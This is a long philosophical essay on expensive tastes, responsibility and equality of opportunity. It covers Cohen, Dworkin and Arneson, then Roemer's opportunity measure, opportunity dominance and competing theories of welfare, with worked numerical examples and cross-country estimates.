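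Cohen argues that Dworkin would already compensate people in Paul's position if the problem were their work. Dworkin imagines Adrian, who can earn a living by making things he enjoys making, and Claude, who can't because nobody wants to buy what he would enjoy making. Dworkin counts satisfying work as a resource, so Claude has a claim to compensation apart from his lower income. Cohen then supposes that Adrian likes fishing and Claude likes photography. Fishing tackle is cheap because enough people fish for manufacturers to produce it in bulk, but cameras are expensive because few people want them. Other people's wants have made both work and leisure satisfying for Adrian and frustrating for Claude, but Dworkin would compensate Claude only for the work.

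The inconsistency is hard to remove. A follower of Dworkin could stop counting satisfying work as a resource. But Dworkin objected to auctioning people's labour because the talented would envy the untalented their combination of work and income, and that objection assumes that work counts as a resource.

Cohen's line also has an awkward consequence. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's book of that name, repeats Sen's point that upbringing tends to give men higher expectations than women, which makes men more expensive to satisfy. Suppose a brother was raised to expect servants and his sister to expect housework. On the same income, he is miserable and she is content. He didn't choose his upbringing, so he seems to have the same kind of claim as Paul.

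Cohen can ask whether the brother could now unlearn his expectations. He can also point out that extra money would put the brother ahead in resources, which count towards advantage along with welfare. Arneson counts only welfare, so he has to rely on the first reply, which fails if the brother cannot change.

### Regretting the price and not the taste

Dworkin's strongest defence is that people identify with their tastes. Paul sees his love of photography as part of who he is and of what makes his life worth living, so it would be strange for him to call it a misfortune like a bad back. Dworkin therefore counts tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances.

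An example from Dworkin's 1981 essay supports this. Jack and Jill have the same resources, health and day-to-day enjoyment, and are about equally successful in their work. Jack thinks any busy life is full of value. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks very few lives are, so she rates her own life much lower than Jack rates his. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs about life. This seems right, and it would be just as right if Jill had not chosen her beliefs.

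Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. If someone wishes they did not have a taste because it frustrates them and interferes with what they want to do, Dworkin treats it as a handicap and would compensate them. His example is a craving for music that is hard to get.

Cohen thinks this example is misdescribed. Most people who love expensive music wish it cost less, not that they didn't love it. Such a person might say that in a perfect world he would have chosen to love this music and would also have chosen for it to be cheap. He accepts responsibility for his taste, but not for needing so much money to satisfy it.

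Arneson makes the same point with an example of two tribes. Suppose the government raises each tribe's income to 1,000, and each spends 400 on the main ingredient of its ceremonies, peyote for the first and a cactus drink for the second. The price of peyote then rises until the first tribe's ceremonies cost 900, leaving it 100 for everything else, while the second tribe still has 600. Like the music lover, the first tribe is complaining about the price, not the religion.

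Identification therefore explains why people don't ask for compensation for *having* a taste, but it doesn't stop them from asking for help with its price. Dworkin can reply that the price reflects what other people must give up, and that those people are entitled to have this taken into account. This is true, but a wheelchair also uses steel and labour that other people could have used, and Dworkin doesn't expect a disabled person to bear that cost, so he needs a further reason for treating tastes differently.

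Cohen suspects that the difference between tastes and powers seems plausible because we assume that people choose their tastes. Dworkin writes interchangeably of deciding what sort of life to pursue and deciding what sort of life one wants. A woman who becomes a cellist chooses that career, but she may never have chosen to prefer it to banking. People also develop many of their powers by training, so tastes do not differ from powers in being formed by the person.

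Cohen tests this suspicion on the man with the craving for music. Suppose a wise teacher had warned him that cultivating the taste would bring him only frustration, and he went ahead anyway. We would probably feel less obliged to help him, even though he now wishes he were rid of it. But some addicts are too unreflective to wish they were rid of their cravings, and it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason.

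Gloominess is another difficulty for Dworkin, because it is neither an ambition nor a lack of some power. He told Cohen that it was a borderline case and suggested compensating gloomy people if they would have insured against it. Cohen likes the suggestion but points out that insurance protects people against bad luck. If it matters that someone would have insured against gloom, it should also matter that they would have insured against ending up with tastes that happen to be expensive.

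### Dworkin's later replies

Dworkin returned to the dispute in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) and in replies to his critics in 2004. Knight (2009) reports in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Dworkin distinguished two kinds of bad luck in the later replies. People have bad "preference luck" if they are unlucky to have expensive preferences, and bad "price luck" if they are unlucky that their preferences cost so much. The music lover and the first tribe complain only about price luck.

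Dworkin's more ambitious reply is that Cohen's line leaves no disadvantages for people to bear themselves. Louis cultivated a taste for claret because he already wanted a certain kind of life, and he had not cultivated that want. If we trace any taste back far enough, we reach one that the person did not choose. Every expensive taste then qualifies for compensation, so equal opportunity for welfare is "equality of welfare under a different name".

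Cohen answers that the two views would still differ in principle even if all expensive tastes were unchosen. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) also argues that Dworkin has not shown that the two views collapse into one, because he moves too quickly from the origin of Louis's motive to whether Louis could have acted differently. Louis may never have chosen to want a more refined life, but he could have taken up chess. Cohen's test is whether people could have avoided the disadvantage, and an unchosen motive does not by itself make a disadvantage unavoidable. Someone who thinks that unchosen motives rule out responsibility altogether will not accept this answer, but that objection raises the general problem of free will rather than a special problem about tastes.

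### The believer's guilt

Scanlon's believer, whose religion makes him feel guilty, is a harder case for Cohen than Louis is. The guilt lowers his welfare, understood as preference satisfaction, yet compensating him for it seems odd. Cohen considers three answers.

Cohen rejects the reply that the guilt reflects the believer's choice of religion. People usually acquire a religion as they acquire a language, by growing up with it, and a convinced believer doesn't choose to go on believing, just as other people don't choose to believe that the world is round.

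Alternatively, Cohen could deny that compensation would be odd. The believer could hardly ask for it himself, since he thinks he ought to feel guilty. But his neighbours may think his religion is false and is ruining his life. Cohen asks whether, if they can't persuade him, they might at least give him priority for scarce places at a sports club. This answer has some appeal, but neighbours who share his religion couldn't accept it.

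Cohen settles on amending his principle. A disadvantage now calls for compensation only if it meets two conditions:

- it is not traceable to the person's choice;
- the person would choose not to suffer from it.

The guilt fails the second condition, because the believer would not get rid of it if he could. The cost of expensive music meets the condition, because admirers of the composer Alban Berg, Cohen's example, don't love his music for costing more to hear than be-bop. They can campaign for a subsidized concert hall without betraying their convictions, and Cohen thinks it might be right to build one even if they have refused free therapy that would rid them of the taste. The cost of plovers' eggs also meets the condition for someone who prefers them because his parents served them at home, since he has no convictions about eggs and would be glad to pay less.

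Scanlon gives the related example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thinks the man's claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to food, even if he cares about the two equally. Cohen sees nothing very odd in the man asking for some public money if his form of worship just happens to be expensive. But if his god demands a monument *because* it is a costly sacrifice, he would not want the cost removed and has no claim.

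Cohen says that the amendment has negligible effects on policy, though he admits that it adds something new to the theory. People have not actually chosen what they merely would choose, so the believer suffers through neither choice nor bad luck. Cohen also concedes part of Dworkin's case, that identifying with a commitment means accepting some of its burdens, though only those that are part of the commitment itself.

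The concession may go too far. A woman's upbringing might convince her that a good wife should have no money or friends of her own. She never chose this conviction, but she would not choose to be free of the burdens it imposes, so the amended principle gives her no claim while she holds it. Cohen asked why the believer's belief should be "sovereign", and that question seems at least as pressing in her case.

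Arneson is better placed to help her, because his 1989 measure uses the preferences people would have after informed and careful thought. He also discusses a man who was raised in a closed religious community such as the Amish, loses his faith, moves to the city and has no idea how to satisfy ordinary secular wants. In principle, this man might need more resources than his neighbours to be their equal, though he would not have needed compensation if he had kept his old values. Arneson doesn't propose compensating people for their upbringing as a policy, because he thinks it would wound innocent parents far more than it would promote equality.

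Scanlon also doubts that the origin of a taste matters. He thinks a person's claim to assistance with an interest is equally strong whether they consciously chose the interest or drifted into it through chance encounters. In his view, the fact that people can choose such an interest shows only that they might never have had it, which makes the interest peripheral from an objective point of view.

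Cohen disagrees. He imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now give up. One developed it knowing exactly what it would cost, while the other acquired it without realizing. Cohen thinks we might owe help to the second as a matter of justice, but to the first only as charity. He also doubts that interests people might not have had are always peripheral. Many people have no religion, but religious people have urgent claims to practise theirs. Scanlon suggests that everyone has religion "or something like it", and Cohen asks what the similarity is. If it is only that both matter greatly to the people who have them, Scanlon is again measuring claims by the strength of people's preferences, which he set out to avoid.

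### Cohen's revision of 2004

In "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004), Cohen changed his position in two ways. According to Knight, one change only makes explicit what Cohen says he had always meant: people must be responsible for their taste being *expensive*, not just for having it.

Knight illustrates this with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry gets the reverse. Steve deliberately cultivated his taste when steaks and hamburgers both cost £2, so each man could have got 50 units for his £10. Steaks now cost £10, which nobody could have foreseen, so Steve can get only 10 units while Harry still gets 50. On Cohen's clarified view, Steve has a claim because he didn't choose this 40-unit disadvantage, even though he chose his taste for steak. He would have no claim if he had known that the price was likely to rise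 and had gambled that it wouldn't.

The other change is more radical. Cohen now distinguishes "brute" tastes from "judgmental" ones, which rest on a judgement that their object is valuable. His liking for Diet Coke is brute, because he doesn't particularly approve of Diet Coke, while a love of Berg's music is likely to be judgmental. Cohen no longer thinks that people must pay for an expensive judgmental taste just because they chose to develop it or could now get rid of it. People identify with such a taste, which is Dworkin's reason for refusing to compensate them. Cohen takes it as a reason to compensate them, because expecting them to leave the taste unsatisfied would be asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them".

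Louis cultivated his taste for claret to make his life better, so the taste seems to rest on a judgement of value, and the revised view seems to give him a claim to his claret. Cohen makes an exception for people who welcome the expense, which would rule Louis out if he were a snob. But if he simply thinks that claret is one of the finest things in life, it is hard to see how Cohen can still reject his claim.

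Knight argues that the revision leaves almost no disadvantages for people to bear themselves. They would have to bear the disadvantages of a taste that they chose but that did not rest on a judgement, and such tastes are hard to find. He imagines how a man named Jerry might have come to like Diet Coke. If Jerry set out to acquire the taste, he must have seen some value in it, so the taste rested on a judgement. If a barman gave him the wrong drink and he was hooked at the first sip, he didn't choose the taste.

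Jerry might also have tried the drink out of curiosity, or because he believes in living as a free spirit. He would then have judged only that trying it was worthwhile, not that Diet Coke was good or bad. Refusing the drink would have meant acting against that judgement, and Knight sees no moral difference between this and acting against a judgement about the taste. Even a man who lets dice choose his drinks has judged that this is a good way to live. Only someone who acts on impulse, without any judgement, would still have to bear the disadvantage himself, yet he seems less responsible than the others. Cohen must therefore either draw an arbitrary line or accept something very close to equality of welfare.

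This criticism is strong against Cohen's distinction as he states it, but it treats all judgements alike. Cohen was worried about alienating people from what is deep in them, and curiosity about a soft drink is rarely deep. He could say that a person's claim to compensation is stronger the more they would have to betray to avoid the taste. Knight objects that this version would compensate people even if they were fully responsible for what they did. He prefers to keep Cohen's 1989 principle and allow that a person's judgements may reduce their responsibility. Someone who could give up the theatre only with great anguish may then be less responsible for the cost of tickets than someone who would hardly miss it.

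Knight leaves open whether judgements have this effect, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A person who thinks hard about what is worth having, finds out what it will cost and goes ahead seems more responsible than most of us usually are. Dworkin thought Louis's deliberateness made his claim less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked.

### If nobody is responsible for anything

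Arneson's and Cohen's lines both require that people are sometimes responsible for what they do. If hard determinism is true, people are never responsible, so Arneson's view amounts to equality of welfare, and society should bring Louis and every unlucky gambler up to everyone else's level. His view stays distinct if some choices are not determined, or if soft determinism is true and people can be responsible even for choices that have causes.

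*The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* argues that this dependence on free will is not a weakness. Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the disadvantages they are responsible for. If nobody is responsible for anything, nobody has to bear a disadvantage under this principle, so it remains true whether or not people have free will. People who want equal outcomes in every case hold a position that is easier to challenge, because they have to assume that nobody is ever responsible.

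This succeeds as a defence of the principle, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do about Louis. Suppose his welfare level is 60 and other people's is 80. If he is responsible for the gap, he is owed nothing, and if he isn't, he is owed the full 20. Officials cannot wait for philosophers to agree, and if they compromise by giving him 10, they will have given him the wrong amount whether or not he is responsible.

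Egalitarians may also be reluctant to accept hard determinism. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick warned that it is risky to deny people's responsibility for their actions while claiming to support their dignity and self-respect. Cohen calls this a very powerful response. He adds that socialists who think there is no free choice should stop describing the human future in inspiring terms, unless they believe that people will acquire free will after the revolution.

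Cohen answers that choices can be more or less genuine, which avoids the need for a sharp line between choice and luck. But this assumes that some choices are at least partly genuine. If hard determinism is true, none are, and a well-informed gambler has as strong a claim to compensation as someone who was tricked into betting. Cohen's approach therefore reduces the dependence on metaphysics, which is all he claims, but does not remove it.

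For tastes, Dworkin's line avoids the problem, because Paul can identify with his love of photography whether or not he could have loved fishing instead. But Dworkin also expects gamblers to bear their losses because they could have declined the bet, and a hard determinist would deny that they could have declined in any sense that makes them responsible.

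## Turning opportunity into a number

The economist John Roemer built a measure of opportunity on a list of things that nobody chooses, such as their sex, birthplace and parents. A society can agree on such a list even though officials cannot settle the problem of free will. Whoever writes the list, rather than the measure itself, determines what counts as choice and what counts as luck.

### Comparing people of equal rank

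In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) starts with an outcome, such as income or life expectancy. He then sorts people into "types" whose members share the same listed circumstances. He uses "effort" to mean anything else that affects the outcome, apart from government policy.

People's circumstances also influence how much effort they make. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 among children of graduates, and from 0.25 to 1.25 among children of parents who left school early. An effort of 1.25 would put a child at the top of the second type but only a quarter of the way up the first. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their type, so an effort of 1.25 counts as trying very hard for a child of early school leavers but not for a child of graduates.

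Roemer applies this to smoking in an essay for Boston Review. A white female college professor has smoked for 8 years and a Black male steelworker for 30. Both are 60 years old, and each is the median smoker of their type. Roemer holds them equally responsible, so if society pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should pay for the steelworker's. If all steelworkers of that age had smoked for 30 years, he would say that not smoking had never really been open to them. Arneson's standard of reasonable prudence has a similar effect, because it expects less of people who find prudence harder.

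Opportunities are equal, for Roemer, when people of the same rank have the same outcome whatever their type. Usually no policy achieves this at every rank. He therefore takes the worst-off type at each rank, averages over the ranks, and chooses the policy φ that gives the highest value of

∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ

Here vᵗ(π, φ) is the outcome under policy φ for someone of type *t* at effort rank π, which runs from 0 (least effort) to 1 (most).

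With only three ranks, the integral is an ordinary average. Suppose there are two types of equal size, and a government can spend the same on every school, spend more on schools for manual workers' children, or tax heavily to pay for an income floor. The incomes, in thousands, are:

| Policy and type | Low effort | Middle effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending: manual workers' children | 10 | 20 | 30 |
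| Equal spending: graduates' children | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Extra spending: manual workers' children | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Extra spending: graduates' children | 16 | 32 | 44 |
| Income floor: manual workers' children | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Income floor: graduates' children | 18 | 26 | 34 |

Under equal spending, the lower incomes at the three ranks are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20. The same calculation gives 28 for extra spending and 22 for the income floor, so Roemer's method selects extra spending.

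| Policy | Average income | Roemer's score | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Extra spending | 29.3 | 28 | 14 |
| Income floor | 24 | 22 | 18 |

Someone who wanted the highest average income would choose equal spending, and someone who cared only about the poorest would choose the floor. Roemer's rule tends to fall between the two because it gives priority to the worse-off type but adds up the results across different levels of effort.

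The rule can also conflict with prioritarianism. Under equal spending, the hardest-working manual workers' children have 30 and the idlest graduates' children have 20. If income is a fair guide to well-being, a prioritarian who ignores responsibility will approve of moving 5 from each child in the first group to each in the second. But the move lowers Roemer's score from 20 to 18.3 and widens the gap between the types at both ranks. Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, reconcile the two approaches by limiting which transfers count as improvements and by dropping strict indifference about who has which level of well-being. Arneson's prioritarianism could also reject the transfer, since it discounts the claims of people who are responsible for being badly off.

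### What is lost between Arneson and Roemer

Roemer's formula would work with welfare, but researchers usually use income because surveys record it. If Smith and Jones have the same income, they then count as equally well off, even though Smith spends most of his on crutches and Jones spends hers on what she wants.

The method also infers people's options from what others of their type have done. The data leave out the lives people could have led but didn't, which Arneson's decision tree includes. Someone who turns down a good salary to save whales appears in the data as having made little effort. The results of a type also don't show what each member could have achieved. Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, point out that some white people lack the ability to reach the highest levels of education, so the average income of white people is a poor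 guide to any one white person's options.

The method also counts everything missing from the list as effort. If lightning leaves Smith unable to work, he falls to the bottom of his type, and the method counts him among its laziest members. Roemer admits that he does not separate luck from effort. He calls this treatment of unlisted factors politically conservative, because it attributes too much to effort and so leads to too little compensation.

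He argues that even a short list supports drastic policies. With the economist Julian Betts, he studied American men who were sixteen in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 a year per pupil in 1989 dollars. They sorted the men into four types by the schooling of their better-educated parent. To equalize opportunities for wages at age thirty on the same budget, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each pupil of the least advantaged type and $1,110 on each of the most advantaged. Betts and Roemer calculated that the average wage would have been 2.6 per cent higher than with equal spending.

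But the same policy would have done little for Black men, whose share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen only from 38.1 to 35.3 per cent. When Betts and Roemer added race to the list, the recommended spending ranged from $679 for white pupils with the best-educated parents to $16,260 for Black pupils whose parents had more than ten years of schooling. The average wage would have been 2 per cent lower than with equal spending.

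A study of income tax shows the same sensitivity. The recommended marginal tax rate for the Netherlands was 47 per cent when parents' education was the only circumstance, and 70 per cent when IQ was added. The actual rate was 53 per cent, so whether the Dutch were taxing too much or too little depends on whether IQ counts as a circumstance. Roemer is right that the method can guide policy before philosophers agree about responsibility, but its results depend heavily on a list of circumstances that philosophers would dispute.

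Hild and Voorhoeve also doubt that rank measures effort. In their example, a third of the population knows the risks of smoking, cares little about health and smokes 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. Another third knows the risks, cares about health and smokes 0 to 5. The rest also care about health, but misleading advertisements led them to underestimate the risks, and they smoke 5 to 15. If we group people by whether they saw the advertisements, the heaviest smokers smoke 15 a day in the group that did and 20 in the group that did not. Roemer's method treats the heaviest smokers in both groups as having tried equally hard, which implies that the advertisements were good for people's health.

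Roemer defends ranking on the ground that nobody is responsible for how effort is distributed within their type. This is plausible when the circumstance shapes the effort, as when poverty discourages study. The defence fails here because the advertisements reached people who already cared about health, rather than making anyone care.

### How much inequality comes from circumstances

Most published estimates measure the inequality between types, which is simpler than working out which policy is best. Researchers replace each person's income with the average for their type, which removes all inequality within types, and then measure the inequality that remains, usually with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all the income.

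In the example above, equal spending gives the two types average incomes of 20 and 40. If everyone had their type's average income, the Gini coefficient would be 0.17. For actual incomes it is 0.30, so inequality of opportunity is 56 per cent of total inequality. Extra spending lowers the Gini coefficient for actual incomes only to 0.22, but it lowers the share due to opportunity to 10 per cent. This calculation compares only the types' averages, so it ignores how prospects vary with effort rank within each type.

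Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026), in *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility*, carried out this calculation for 72 countries with two-thirds of the world's population. Their surveys record at least five of seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, place of birth, and each parent's education and occupation. A computer program repeatedly splits a sample by whichever circumstance is most strongly associated with income, and the preferred estimates average 200 such sets of splits. The mean share is 40.9 per cent. These are the latest figures for some of the larger or more extreme cases:

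| Country and survey year | Total inequality | Inequality between types | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2017 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 76.7% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 65.7% |
| India, 2012 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 53.0% |
| China, 2018 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 44.1% |
| United States, 2014 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 41.6% |
| Germany, 2019 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 31.3% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 29.5% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 26.9% |

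The share of inequality due to circumstances can give a different impression from the amount. Circumstances account for over a quarter of inequality in Denmark, but there is so little inequality there that the gaps between types are small.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has made its own estimates for 29 member countries and three that are applying to join (*Building pathways to opportunity*, 2025). Its *Levels and trends in inequality of opportunity* puts the average share at more than a quarter. The share is below 15 per cent in Switzerland and several Nordic countries, and above 35 per cent in eight countries, including the United States, Spain and Poland. The average is higher than it was twenty years ago.

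Ferreira and colleagues put Switzerland's inequality of opportunity at 32.9 per cent, more than twice the OECD's figure, although both use data from 2019. The OECD measures income before taxes and benefits for people aged 25 to 59, while Ferreira and colleagues measure income after taxes and benefits for all adults. They also use different lists of circumstances. A figure for a country's inequality of opportunity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

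Most estimates are lower bounds because no survey records every circumstance. The OECD's *Opportunities and the fairness of economic outcomes* explains that inequality caused by unrecorded circumstances is attributed to effort. When the OECD added region of residence to a shorter list of circumstances, the share of inequality attributed to circumstances rose by more than 8 percentage points in Finland, France, Italy and Spain, though adults partly choose where they live. Both studies also assume that households share their income equally, which hides most inequality between husbands and wives.

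If researchers divide a sample into thousands of tiny types, they run the opposite risk, because the averages will differ by chance and the estimate will be too high. Ferreira and colleagues chose their method to limit both errors.

The figures are lower bounds only for people who regard every effect of the listed circumstances as unfair. Hild and Voorhoeve note that parents' education correlates with inborn ability. Someone who thinks able people may fairly earn more would regard part of the American 41.6 per cent as fair. Arneson and Cohen would not, since nobody chooses their inborn ability.

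### Ranking some policies and leaving others unranked

Roemer's score can order every policy only because he chose to average across ranks. Hild and Voorhoeve think that equal opportunity itself doesn't support any particular way of weighing ranks against each other. They propose a weaker test, "opportunity dominance", which compares people who are alike in every respect that may legitimately affect their outcomes. One policy dominates another if the worst-off people in every such group do at least as well under it, and those in at least one group do better. If the worst-off do equally well under both policies, the test compares the second-worst-off, and so on.

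If effort is the only legitimate source of inequality, extra spending dominates equal spending in the example, because the lower incomes at low, middle and high effort are 14, 28 and 42 instead of 10, 20 and 30. The income floor is better than extra spending at low effort but worse at middle and high effort, so neither dominates the other. The test therefore rules out equal spending, but choosing between the other two requires a further principle.

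Hild and Voorhoeve apply this to average American incomes in 1999. They treat education as a legitimate source of inequality and race as an illegitimate one, allow only transfers based on race, and assume that a fifth of the money is lost in transfer. The undominated policies take between about $500 and $2,000 from each white worker, so doing nothing is ruled out. Among these policies, someone who wants the highest average income and someone who gives absolute priority to the poorest would both choose the one that takes the least, $501. Roemer's rule, applied to the same groups, would take $1,940.

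The test ranks policies, not people's options. Hild and Voorhoeve suggest that if we could put a value on each person's options, we could treat that value as the good to distribute. We could also use the same reasoning to compare two people's lists of courses directly. In the earlier example, Smith's courses are worth 80, 60 and 40 and Jones's are worth 80, 30 and 10, so Smith's list dominates Jones's. Brown's are worth 78, 67 and 40, and neither his list nor Smith's dominates the other. Comparing lists this way avoids guessing how likely people are to choose each course, but it leaves many of the pairs we would want to compare unranked.

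### Weighting a mixed measure

Cohen's access to advantage has a similar gap, because it counts both resources and welfare but Cohen doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Rawls had the same difficulty with primary goods. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, report that Rawls never found a successful way to combine them into an index.

Suppose a cheerful cleaner has access to 60 units of resources and 90 of welfare, and a gloomy lawyer has access to 80 and 60. If resources have a weight of *w* and welfare a weight of 1 − *w*, their levels of advantage are

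Cleaner: 60*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 30*w*

Lawyer: 80*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 20*w*

The cleaner is ahead if *w* is below 0.6, and the lawyer is ahead if it is above. People who disagree about the exact weight can therefore still agree about who is worse off. If everyone puts *w* between 0.3 and 0.5, they will all agree that the lawyer is worse off. Rough agreement about weights settles many more cases than dominance alone, which cannot rank these two.

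The weights also depend on the units. Doubling all the figures for resources has the same effect on the ranking as doubling their weight relative to welfare, so anyone who defends a particular weight also has to defend the choice of units.

Some economists told Rawls that the obvious way to combine different goods was to use each person's own preferences. This would give every good a weight but turn the index into a measure of preference satisfaction. If Tiny Tim cared little about getting around, his wheelchair would count for little. Cohen counted resources separately to avoid that result.

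### When an index makes everyone worse off

In *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2007) argues that if a theory of justice measures people's positions by an index of several kinds of means and ignores their preferences, it is generally possible to make everyone better off by departing from what the theory requires. He thinks this should also trouble people who care more about freedom or consent than about welfare, since everyone affected would have reason to agree to the departure.

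Suppose Ana and Ben each have 8 crates of apples and 8 of fish, and the index counts every crate as 1. A crate of apples adds 3 units to Ana's welfare and a crate of fish adds 1, while for Ben apples add 1 and fish add 3. They would like to exchange all her fish for all his apples, but a quarter of the food they exchange would spoil on the journey. Ana would end up with 14 crates of apples and Ben with 14 crates of fish.

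| | Index, each | Welfare, each |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 16 | 32 |
| Exchange | 14 | 42 |

A government that wants the highest equal index will forbid the exchange, although it would give both of them 10 more units of welfare.

The best reply is that a measure of opportunity should count what people can get, not what they hold after trading. Letting Ana and Ben trade gives each of them another option, and each can still keep 8 crates of both foods. Their access to goods has not shrunk, so an egalitarian who equalizes access has no reason to stop them. Dworkin's auction also allows such choices.

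This answers the objection when people can trade for themselves, but not when a government has to choose for them, for example between two packages of public services that nobody can exchange. If one package scores 16 on the index and the other 14, but both Ana and Ben prefer the second, then under a theory that relies on the index, the government should still choose the first.

A mixed measure like Cohen's is less exposed to this conflict, because it includes welfare. With the table's figures, it ranks the second package higher as long as goods have less than five-sixths of the weight. But any positive weight on goods will still produce some case of conflict. If the second package gave each of them an index of 11.2 and a welfare level of 33.6, both would still prefer it to the first, yet the measure would rank it lower if goods had more than a quarter of the weight.

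A defender of such a measure can accept this and deny that welfare, as Kaplow understands it, is all that matters. Someone who thinks mobility is valuable in itself will expect a measure that includes it to conflict sometimes with what people prefer. This position is reasonable for mobility or political standing, but much harder to hold about crates of fish, which are worth having only for what they do for people.

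### Resources as a proxy

Kaplow suggests that measures of means appeal to us for instrumental reasons. Arneson allowed resources as a rough proxy for welfare for such a reason, because he thought the agencies responsible for distribution would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts about people's opportunities. Most of the estimates above use income as a proxy in this way, since researchers can survey income but not decision trees.

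Arneson's test asks whether better information about welfare would change our view. It applies to the choice between proxies as well as to Tiny Tim's wheelchair. Suppose researchers found that people's expected years of good health predicted their opportunities for welfare far better than household income did. Someone who had used income only as a proxy would then have good reason to compare people by health instead. If they saw no reason to switch, they would be treating equality of income as a goal in itself.

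## How much each measure assumes about what is good for people

Anyone who uses income as a proxy for welfare must have some idea of what welfare is, or they could not tell whether income is a good proxy. The measures between resources and welfare can seem not to require such an idea. If a society gives people good opportunities and lets them choose, perhaps nobody in government has to decide what makes a life go well.

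Equal opportunity for welfare lets people choose how to live, but it still assumes a view about which lives are good. A government that has given a young woman good options need not care which one she takes. To tell whether her options are as good as her neighbour's, though, it has to put a value on them. It therefore has to value more lives than a government that equalizes welfare itself, which only has to value the life she actually leads.

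### Three school-leavers and three theories of welfare

Suppose Clara can become an architect, which is absorbing but stressful, or a librarian, which is pleasant. Dev has the same two options, but he has chronic back pain that no treatment relieves. Elsie lives by the sea and can run a surf shop with her friends or pick fruit. The table scores each life by enjoyment, by preference satisfaction and by an objective list that includes enjoyment, achievement, knowledge and friendship.

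| | Enjoyment | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: architect | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| Clara: librarian | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Dev: architect | 35 | 65 | 80 |
| Dev: librarian | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Elsie: surf shop | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| Elsie: fruit picking | 65 | 45 | 40 |

Clara has better options than Dev on all three theories. The pain makes his life less enjoyable, he wants to be rid of it, and it interferes a little with his work and friendships.

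Whether Clara or Elsie has better options depends on the theory of welfare. Elsie's are better if enjoyment is what matters, and Clara's are better by the objective list. By preference satisfaction, Elsie has the better first choice and Clara the better second, so neither woman's options dominate the other's. Which of Clara's own options is best also depends on the theory, since she would enjoy the library more but scores higher as an architect on the other two theories.

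Anyone using Arneson's measure needs a theory of welfare before deciding whether Clara or Elsie has a claim to help. Cohen generally means his arguments to hold whether welfare means enjoyment or preference satisfaction, but an official measuring Elsie's access to advantage would have to choose between the two.

### The South Pole and a restaurant in Omsk

Sen proposes measuring what people are able to do, which might avoid the need for a theory of welfare. In 1989 Arneson agreed with much of Sen's view and placed equal capability in the same family as his own measure, but he still objected that a person can do or become indefinitely many things. Someone has to combine these capabilities into an index, and most of them don't seem to belong in one. Arneson's examples are being able to trek to the South Pole, to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, and to scratch a neighbour's dog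 at the exact moment of its worst daily itch. He doesn't want to do any of these things and has no reason to think he ever will, so it doesn't matter to him whether he can. He doubts that there is any objective way to pick out the capabilities that do matter, and concludes that we must weigh them by each person's own ideally considered preferences.

Midfare has the same problem, because someone has to decide which effects of a good are good for the person. A bowl of soup nourishes the person who eats it, warms their hands and leaves garlic on their breath, and it takes a judgement to count the nourishment but not the garlic.

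Sen is willing to leave some people unranked. "Incompleteness is not an embarrassment," he writes. This answers the complaint that capabilities do not add up to a single score, but it leaves open which capabilities to count. If we counted all of them, we could rank hardly anyone, because almost everyone can do something that a better-off person can't. For example, a penniless man in Omsk can walk to the Irtysh before breakfast, which a millionaire in Lisbon can't do.

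Arneson's examples show that we need some way to select capabilities, but not that only preferences can do it. The capabilities in his examples look worthless partly because he describes them so narrowly. Most people value being able to travel, and a polar trek is just one use of that ability. A harder case for Sen is someone who doesn't value a capability that almost any list would include. Clayton and Williams, in *Some Questions for Egalitarians*, suggest that although most women would regret being infertile, some might welcome it because it removes the risk of an unwanted pregnancy. A fixed list would count these women as disadvantaged, and might entitle them to compensation for something they are glad of. That seems wrong, which supports Arneson's case for using preferences.

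Arneson had rejected perfectionist standards of value, but he concedes in a footnote that a perfectionist component "may thus be needed" to say which preferences were formed in a healthy way. He adds that we should not be too quick to dismiss a capability because the person who has it does not value it. Developing and using one's capacities may be part of forming preferences in a healthy way, even if it never helps to satisfy those preferences.

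Suppose a boy grows up in a family of shepherds who never teach him to read. He is content, and even after careful thought he would place no value on reading. Judged only by his preferences, he has lost nothing. Someone who thinks the family wronged him by narrowing what he could come to care about is using a standard of healthy upbringing that does not come from his preferences. Arneson's second-best preferences increase the need for such a standard, because they take a poor upbringing as given.

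Clayton and Williams think every plausible measure based wholly on preferences needs an account of which preferences are authentic, because people may unconsciously adjust their desires to modest circumstances. They point out that resource measures that use preferences to identify inequalities, as Dworkin's does, also need such an account.

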